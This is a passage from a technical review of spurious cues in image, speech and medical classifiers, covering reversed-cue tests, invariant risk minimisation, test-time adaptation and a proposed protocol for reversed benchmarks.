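The Michigan test set has only 111 patients, but the other two have 1,000 each. The AUC also fell when Jabbour and colleagues linked age, weight or race to the diagnosis. It did not fall when they linked pacemakers to the diagnosis, but that result is uncertain because only 9% of the Michigan patients had one.

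Although none of these figures is below 0.5, the MIMIC-CXR result suggests what a reversal would do. Each pair that the AUC counts has one sick and one healthy patient. If the test set has equal numbers of men and women, half of these pairs share a sex, a quarter have the sexes arranged as in training, and a quarter have them reversed:

AUC = ½ AUC(same sex) + ¼ AUC(matched) + ¼ AUC(reversed)

If the network orders nearly all the matched pairs correctly and does no worse than chance on the same-sex pairs, an overall AUC of 0.53 means that its AUC on the reversed pairs is at most about 0.12. An AUC close to chance after removing a cue can therefore hide a strong flip in part of the test set.

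*MIMM-X* (2025) trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs using data that linked the diagnosis to both sex and age, then tested them on data with those links inverted. Its method for separating sex and age from the disease had the highest accuracy on the inverted set, 70.4%.

Medical treatment can create a similar cue without any selection by an experimenter. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a network by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them, which is still well above chance. Reversing the cue would require images of healthy patients with drains and untreated patients with collapsed lungs.

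### Real photographs as JPEG, generated images as PNG

Many data sets for detecting generated images store the two classes in different file formats. In GenImage, a large benchmark, the real photographs are stored as JPEG, which discards fine detail, and the generated images as PNG, which is lossless. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, trained ResNet-50 detectors on these data and then compressed the test images.

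Accuracy averaged over all combinations of training and test generators was 53.9% at JPEG quality 95, which is very light compression, and 50.6% at quality 80. The detectors still classified the real photographs as real, but they now classified nearly all the generated images as real too. A detector that labels every JPEG as real scores 50% when both classes are in that format.

Compression might also have destroyed the traces of generation. To check this, Grommelt and colleagues used real portraits stored as PNG, which contain no such traces. A detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney classified 80.5% of the uncompressed portraits as real, 94.8% at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. Compression therefore made this detector more likely to classify images as real even when they had no traces to destroy.

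The two experiments together give a rough estimate of accuracy under a full reversal, where real images are PNGs and generated ones are JPEGs. A detector that accepted 80% of the real images and caught about 1% of the fakes would be about 41% accurate. This estimate combines results from different image collections and detectors, so it indicates only that a mild flip is plausible.

When Grommelt and colleagues gave both training classes the same JPEG quality, average accuracy on test images at quality 95 rose from 53.9% to 67.2%. Image size was a second cue, because the generators produce a few fixed sizes. Detectors made more mistakes on real photographs that were close in size to the fakes they were trained on.

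The problem persists in later work. *BIAS-ID* (2026) concludes that a detector with such a bias bases its verdict mainly on how compressed an image is, whether or not the image is real. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a collection of real and generated faces in which each class has its own JPEG quantisation table, the list of numbers that sets how coarsely each frequency is rounded. Software could therefore separate the classes using only the file header. Detectors that did well on this collection failed on screenshots, which had all been compressed the same way. But the screenshots also differed in content, so the failure does not prove that the detectors had relied on compression.

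### Swapping file formats

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, using 7,200 images from 24 evaluation sets. They prepared each image in four versions: unprocessed, JPEG, WebP, and a simulation of three successive posts on social media. Pairing each version of the real images with each version of the generated ones gives 16 combinations, including some in which the two classes swap formats.

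The table shows six of the ten trained detectors tested. The format gap is the average change in AUC when the real and generated images swap versions.

| Detector | Mean AUC | Format gap | AUC in the worst pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 0.486 | 0.357 | 0.132 |
| UnivFD | 0.497 | 0.149 | 0.346 |
| GAPL | 0.776 | 0.264 | 0.457 |
| OmniAID v1 | 0.890 | 0.127 | 0.703 |
| SimplicityPrevails | 0.921 | 0.030 | 0.886 |
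| CuRe | 0.919 | 0.006 | 0.911 |

Three detectors fall below chance in their worst pairing, NPR clearly so. NPR and UnivFD perform at about chance on average, so they detect little core evidence that could offset the format cue, and even a moderate bias toward one format can reverse the ranking. GAPL is a better detector that also relies heavily on format, but its worst AUC is only slightly below 0.5. The four detectors missing from the table all stay above 0.57.

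File format hardly affects the newest detectors. SimplicityPrevails and CuRe build on large pretrained vision models. Xu and colleagues suggest that such models learned to tell real images from generated ones from their pretraining data, so a detector built on one has less need for a shortcut.

An AUC below 0.5 can have causes other than a reversed format cue. NPR scores 0.366 on the Synthbuster test set, but according to *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024), this set stores both classes uncompressed, so a reversed format cue is an unlikely explanation. A clearer example is RIGID, a detector that needs no training. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), it still had AUCs of 0.400 and 0.436 on images from two generators after a correction for the format difference. Without training, RIGID cannot have learned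 a cue that later reversed, so its designers' assumption about which class should score higher must be wrong for these generators.

### A watermark that means "carton"

Li and colleagues found a naturally occurring spurious cue in ImageNet. Many of the training photographs labelled "carton" have a Chinese watermark across the middle, apparently from the websites of carton factories. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has one. ResNet-50 correctly classifies 48% of those cartons, compared with 76% of all validation images.

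ImageNet-W tests for reliance on the mark by adding a similar translucent watermark to every validation image. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, while its accuracy over all 1,000 classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average fall over a range of models was 10.7 points. None of these models came near chance, which is 0.1%. The intervention is also not a full reversal, because cartons get the mark too.

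Other effects might have contributed to the fall in accuracy. The average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so most of the new errors were probably predictions of other classes. The watermark may have hidden part of the object, but this cannot be the main cause. In a related experiment, Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images with and without watermarks, and the fall shrank from 25.4 to 5.8 points, so the earlier layers must have kept most of the information about the objects.

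Li and colleagues also report that suppressing one ImageNet cue strengthens others, but the evidence is weaker than for UrbanCars. For example, training on images with altered textures raised the carton effect from 30 to 36 points, which is a difference of three images because ImageNet has 50 validation images per class.

### Visible marks on generated video

Some video generators put a visible logo on their output, which can become a cue like the audio watermarks in synthetic speech. In *RobustSora*, Wang, Liu and Sun (2025) trained or fine-tuned detectors on 2,800 generated videos with logos and 2,400 real videos without them. They then erased the logos from generated test videos and added the logo of the generator Sora 2 to real ones.

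Erasing the marks reduced the ten detectors' detection rates for generated videos by 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points. Adding a mark to real videos had effects on accuracy ranging from a 9.0-point fall to a 1.6-point rise, but the rise was not statistically significant.

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy under the two changes separately, but the detectors classify each video independently, so averaging the two figures gives the accuracy under a full reversal. For the best detector, DuB3D-FF, accuracy falls from 82% to 74%. Across all ten detectors, accuracy under reversal ranges from 54% to 74%, so none falls below chance.

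Painting over a mark to erase it could itself leave traces. As a control, Wang and colleagues painted over an equally large area without a mark, and accuracy changed by at most 2 points. Most of the fall in accuracy therefore comes from the loss of the mark, but it is less clear that the detectors had learned to use it. One of the ten, D3, needs no training, yet it lost 6.6 points when the marks were erased and 7.5 when they were added to real videos, about as much as the trained detectors lost. The marks may disturb the motion measurements that D3 uses, and the same could be true of other detectors.

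The added mark also matches only part of the training data, because Sora 2 made 1,070 of the 3,500 generated videos in the collection. A cue that takes several forms is probably harder to learn than white noise or a single audio watermark.

### Flips with planted and natural cues

The next table compares the tests in which the cue switched to the opposite class, including Colored MNIST. The file-format row includes detectors, such as B-Free and DDA, whose developers aligned the real and generated training images to avoid such cues. The other rows cover detectors without any remedy for these cues.

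| Test | Origin of the cue | Result when reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Planted | 17.1% accuracy | 50% |
| UrbanCars, both cues | Planted | 28.4% accuracy | 50% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | Planted | 47.0–83.8% accuracy | 25% |
| Skin-lesion trap sets | Natural, strengthened by selection | AUC of 0.447, 0.526 and 0.58 | 0.5 |
| File formats, worst pairing | Natural | AUC of 0.132–0.911 | 0.5 |
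| Marks on generated video | Natural | 54–74% accuracy | 50% |

Planted cues caused clear flips in two of the three benchmarks. With natural cues, one of three networks fell below chance on skin lesions, three of ten detectors did on file formats, and none of ten did on video. Of these four below-chance results, only NPR's and UnivFD's are far below chance, and both detectors had little core evidence.

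The difference is partly due to the strength of the cue. Experimenters can tie a planted cue to nearly every training example, whereas the strongest artefact in the skin-lesion data had a correlation of only 0.36, even after deliberate selection. The results with dogs and the newest image detectors suggest that pretrained features also help a network resist a reversal.

We can't use these counts to estimate how often flips occur in practice. Researchers design planted cues to expose a weakness, and Lynch and colleagues chose their harder tasks by looking for combinations on which ordinary training did badly. Tests of natural cues are biased towards too few flips, because most of them remove the cue or give it to both classes, as with the chest X-rays and GenImage. A detector that relies completely on the cue will then score close to 50%.

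## Removing the cue, and the limits of reversed tests as benchmarks

A developer can remove a spurious cue's link to the label in the training data, train the detector to ignore the cue, or correct the detector after the link has changed. These repairs differ mainly in how much the developer has to know about the cue.

### Putting the cue on both classes

Finding a cue in a recording multiplies the odds that the recording is bona fide by this ratio:

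P(cue | bona fide) / P(cue | spoof)

If the cue marks every spoof and no bona fide speech, the ratio is zero and the cue determines the class. If it marks the same share of each class, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. The watermark repair described earlier marked half of each class, which gives the detector many recordings with the cue and many without it.

This works only if the developer knows the cue and can reproduce it. If the cue is known but can't be reproduced, the developer can change how much the existing examples count. In *Beyond Invariance*, Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) compared two ways to do this. Subsampling keeps an equal number of examples for each combination of class and cue and discards the rest. Logit adjustment keeps every example but corrects the scores during training for how common each combination is.

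On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which negation words are the cue, subsampling cut average accuracy from 82.7% to 72.2% and did not improve worst-group accuracy, which went from 68.6% to 67.9%. Logit adjustment raised worst-group accuracy to 76.3%.

Both methods need at least a few examples of every combination of class and noise. The training sets with planted noise contain no bona fide speech with the noise and no spoofs without it, so only adding the noise to bona fide speech or removing it from spoofs can break the link between noise and class.

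Balancing also can't restore evidence that the cue hides. Sun and colleagues give the extreme case of an input that is 1 if either the class or the cue is 1. When the cue is present, the input is always 1 and doesn't depend on the class, however well the developer balances the data. And balancing one cue leaves the others in place, so the UrbanCars networks relied more on the background when the second object stopped being useful.

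### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for spurious cues that nobody has identified. It needs training data from several sources, called environments, that differ in the strength of the cue. Cows might stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, while a cow's shape indicates "cow" equally well in both. IRM looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

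Finding such features exactly is a hard optimisation problem, so Arjovsky and colleagues used an approximation. It minimises the following sum over the environments *e*:

∑ₑ [ *R*ₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of *R*ₑ(*w*Φ) at *w* = 1)² ]

Φ is the network's score, *w* is a number that multiplies every score, *R*ₑ is the average loss in environment *e*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If scaling all the scores slightly up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the slope of that loss with respect to *w* is not zero, and the penalty is positive.

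In Colored MNIST, for example, suppose the loss is half the squared difference between the score and a label of +1 or −1. The best score from a single two-valued cue is then plus or minus the cue's correlation with the label. Colour has a correlation of 0.6 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other. A compromise of 0.7 is too large in the first and too small in the second, with slopes of +0.07 and −0.07. Shape has a correlation of 0.5 in both environments, so a score of ±0.5 is optimal in both and the penalty is zero.

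In the experiment, the network trained with IRM was 70.8% accurate in training and 66.9% accurate on the reversed test set. On the same test set, the network with ordinary training was 17.1% accurate and the greyscale network was 73.0% accurate.

IRM depends on variation between environments. If white noise marked every spoof in every environment, noise would pass the invariance test as easily as real traces of synthesis. IRM therefore could not have fixed the speech detectors using their own training data.

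### Objections to the practical version

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and changed the error rates. The shape bit disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. The colour bit disagrees with it 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments and 90% of the time in the test environment. Using the same squared loss, they compared the ideal form of IRM with the practical form under an infinitely strong penalty.

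| Predictor | Loss, first training environment | Loss, second training environment | Loss, reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical version depends on colour even more than ordinary training does. Its penalty uses only one average per environment, in which errors can cancel. When shape and colour agree, its score is 0.96, slightly above the best value in either training environment (0.95 and 0.93). When they disagree, its score is 0.29, below the best values of 0.38 and 0.50. Scaling all the scores up would correct one error and worsen the other, and these effects cancel, so the slope is zero. Adding environments does not help if colour is wrong in fewer than 28% of the examples in each new one.

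All the predictors except the constant zero follow shape and misclassify 10% of the test examples, so this failure is not a label flip. These predictors differ only in how large their scores are. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on an image version of the problem, practical IRM did about as well as ordinary training.

Kamath and colleagues' objection to how Arjovsky and colleagues selected the model matters more for the 66.9%. Arjovsky and colleagues tried random training settings for IRM and kept the network with the best minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, so the reversed test data helped choose the model. Kamath and colleagues repeated the original experiment with squared loss and chose the network with the lowest value of IRM's training objective. That network's test loss was clearly higher than that of a predictor that always outputs zero. IRM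 can find a good network on this problem, but a developer without reversed data may not recognise it.

Results under a common selection procedure are less favourable. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) cites official Colored MNIST results from DomainBed, a suite for testing methods on unseen environments, in which neither ordinary training nor any specialised method exceeded 10.5% accuracy when the colour was reversed. In medical data with artificial cues, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that specialised methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the cue was extremely strong, and still did poorly.

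On benchmarks without a deliberately reversed cue, IRM brings little or no benefit. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports 62.2% for both IRM and ordinary training on PACS, which tests recognition across photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. With different networks, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 81.1% for IRM and 83.8% for ordinary training. In *Domain Generalization*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training has been hard to beat mainly on data sets where the inputs change but their relation to the label does not. A method like IRM has little to correct on such data sets.

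### Using the cue after it has reversed

A reversed cue still carries information, which an invariant detector discards. On the reversed Colored MNIST test, flipping the ordinary network's predictions would raise its accuracy from 17.1% to 82.9%. That is higher than the greyscale network's accuracy and above the 75% limit for any classifier that uses shape alone.

Swapping works less well for a detector that mixes the cue with core evidence, because it inverts both. The watermark-trained AASIST had an EER of 74.6% under reversal, which swapping would reduce to 25.4%, still above the 16.4% of the control trained without the watermark. Swapping would also raise the watermark-trained detector's EER from 31.2% to 68.8% on recordings without watermarks, and from 0.7% to 99.3% if the watermark were back on the spoofs.

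Sun and colleagues adapt the detector more selectively. Their classifier predicts the class *y* and the cue *z* together, which for a noise cue gives four combinations. The adaptation then corrects for how common each combination is in the test data:

P_test(*y*, *z* | *x*) ∝ P_train(*y*, *z* | *x*) × P_test(*y*, *z*) / P_train(*y*, *z*)

Suppose 45% of the training recordings are noisy spoofs and 5% are noisy bona fide speech, and the core evidence in one noisy recording favours "spoof" by 2 to 1. With the training proportions, the odds of a spoof are 2 × 45 to 5, or 18 to 1. If the proportions swap in the test data, the odds become 2 × 5 to 45, or 2 to 9, and the verdict changes to bona fide. An invariant detector would give odds of 2 to 1 in both cases.

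The test proportions are unknown but can be estimated from unlabelled test data. The procedure starts with the training proportions, computes the four probabilities for every test recording, and averages each one over the recordings to get new proportions. It then repeats the calculation with the new proportions until they settle.

Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on Colored MNIST and on chest X-rays from CheXpert, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the cue was the patient's sex. They tested each classifier on 21 mixtures, ranging from a fully matched cue to a fully reversed one. As the cue reversed, the AUC of the ordinarily trained classifiers fell steadily, while that of the invariant classifiers stayed level. The adapted classifiers had the same AUC as the invariant ones when cue and class were unrelated, and a higher AUC towards both ends of the range. On Colored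 MNIST, this held even when they adapted using only 64 unlabelled test images.

### What adaptation assumes

The main assumption is that recordings within each combination of class and cue look the same in training and test, and only the proportions of these combinations change. A new synthesis system or a different kind of noise would violate it. The classifier's probabilities must also be calibrated, so that verdicts given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time.

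The training data need labels for the cue as well as the class, though not for every example. Sun and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 88.7% on Waterbirds with cue labels on only an eighth of the training set, and 88.4% with cue labels on all of it. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the same reduction in labels lowered worst-group accuracy from 79.3% to 73.4%.

Adaptation also depends on core evidence. If half of the test recordings are noisy, counting them does not reveal whether they are the spoofs or the bona fide speech. Only other differences between the classes can show that, so a detector that had learned only the noise could not detect the reversal. The correction also requires every combination of class and cue to occur in training, because it divides by each combination's training proportion. Detectors trained on a perfectly planted cue fail or nearly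 fail both requirements.

Even when the assumptions hold, adaptation can greatly reduce accuracy on a rare group. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and sex is the cue, adaptation raised accuracy from 91% to 98% in one group and from 95% to 99% in another. It lowered accuracy from 96% to 81% in a third group and from 85% to 51% in the fourth. With GroupDRO training, accuracy in the fourth group was 87%. On Waterbirds, adaptation raised accuracy in all four groups.

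Ignoring the cue is therefore safer when errors in a rare group would be serious, when inputs arrive one at a time, or when the proportions change faster than anyone can estimate them. It is also safer when someone else controls the cue. A fraudster who learned that a bank's detector currently treats noise as a sign of genuine speech could add noise to every spoof. The law or fairness may also rule out using an attribute such as sex, even if it would improve accuracy.

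### How methods exploited a known reversal

A benchmark that always reverses the cue encourages researchers to develop methods that rely on the reversal. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found this in VQA-CP, a benchmark for answering questions about images. In ordinary data sets of such questions, the first words often predict the answer. For example, the answer to a question beginning "Is there a" is usually "yes". VQA-CP redistributes the questions so that answers that are common for a given opening in training tend to be rare for it in the test, and vice versa.

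To show how much accuracy this regularity alone can give, Teney and colleagues built a baseline that uses only the opening of the question, without the rest of it or the image. It draws an answer at random, favouring those that were rare after the same opening in training. The table compares it with a standard trained network on yes/no questions. "In-domain" questions were held out from the training set.

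| Method | Reversed test | In-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Random, following training frequencies | 25.9% | 70.1% |
| Random, with frequencies inverted | 83.3% | 55.4% |
| Trained network | 43.0% | 79.5% |
| Trained network, top answer forbidden | 82.4% | 44.1% |

The best published method scored 72.8% on the same reversed questions, below a baseline that had no access to the images. Excluding the trained network's preferred answer worked almost as well, because when only two answers are plausible, this selects the other one. Inversion fails when many answers are possible. On questions whose answer is not yes, no or a number, the inverted random baseline was right 0.02% of the time.

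VQA-CP had no official validation set, so almost all researchers tuned their methods on the test set. Few intended to cheat, but this tuning favours whatever exploits the reversal. They also checked in-domain accuracy only after retraining on another data set with more balanced answers, which hid how much their methods had reduced it. A reversed test is even easier to game with a binary detector, because the detector has only one other answer to give.

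### When ordinary accuracy picks the wrong detector

Many researchers simply choose the model with the best ordinary test score. Across many benchmarks, models that do better on familiar data also do better on shifted data, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". The pattern fails when models gain accuracy on familiar data from a cue that the shift removes. In the worked example with two bell-curve cues, the detector that used both cues did far better in the matched condition than the one that used only the core cue, but far worse in the reversed condition.

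Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong training labels can reverse the pattern. They trained networks on versions of Colored MNIST until the networks fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, then tested them on data with correct labels and a weaker colour cue. Higher ordinary accuracy went with higher shifted accuracy when none or 15% of the training labels were wrong, but with lower shifted accuracy when 20% or 25% were. The original Colored MNIST has 25% wrong labels, so it falls in the range where a better ordinary test score can go with worse accuracy on shifted data.

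The same reversal appeared in more than 400 models trained on satellite images, where the region was a cue to the object and half of the training labels were noisy. The relation was negative only for models that had memorised the noisy labels, and it was positive when training stopped earlier or the labels were clean. A spurious cue alone was therefore not enough to reverse the ranking in these experiments.

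Sanyal and colleagues argue that a model can memorise a wrong label only by using features unrelated to the class. These features do little harm on familiar data, but a shift can change many of them at once. A larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise. In a linear simulation with noisy labels, adding data raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data.

### How strong the shift has to be

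Ignoring a cue improves a detector's score on a benchmark only if the cue changes enough. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives as a sufficient condition that the spurious correlation reverses or weakens enough relative to the noise around it.

The two-cue example puts a number on "weak enough". If *r* is again the share of the spurious cue's separation *b* that remains at test time, the core cue, with separation *a*, does better alone than the combined detector when

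*r* < *a*(√(*a*² + *b*²) − *a*) / *b*²

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the core cue alone gives a lower EER than the combined detector once the spurious cue falls below 24% of its original strength, well before the labels flip. At half strength, the combined detector is still better, with an EER of 19% against 31% for the core cue alone. A benchmark can thus penalise a shortcut without reversing it, but one that weakens the shortcut only mildly will reward the detector that uses it.

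Most benchmarks seem to have mild shifts. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derived the conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features and proved that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading data sets they examined still show it. These included image data from DomainBed and from WILDS, another widely used suite, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). Success on such data is weak evidence that a method resists spurious cues.

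An average can also hide a strong shift in part of the test data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard shifted test sets for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on ordinary data tend to have lower accuracy. Some contained more than half of the test set. Such a search will find some examples by chance, but the subsets were also coherent in content. MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes a medical case in which chest X-ray models that made better diagnoses overall did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity.

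### A protocol for reversed tests

These problems suggest the following procedure for a binary detector and a cue that software can add:

1. Set the reversed test data aside before training. Choose the model and its settings on other data. If a method needs reversed examples for tuning, use a different cue for them, such as compression for tuning and noise for the final test.
2. Train one detector with the cue on the spoofs, one with the cue on the bona fide speech, and a control on untouched recordings. Repeat each training run from several random starting points.
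3. Test every detector, without retraining, on four versions of the same recordings, with the cue on the spoofs, on the bona fide speech, on both classes and on neither. These cover the matched, absent and reversed conditions and show how much evidence the cue hides.
4. Treat intermediate shares of each class as well. A method that has merely learned to expect a reversal will do badly when the cue is matched or only partly reversed.
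5. Report the EER for each condition instead of an average over conditions. Show the scores of each class on one common scale, and give misses and false alarms at a threshold fixed on untouched development data.
6. Test several cues one at a time, then in pairs, because two cues can flip a detector that withstands either one alone.
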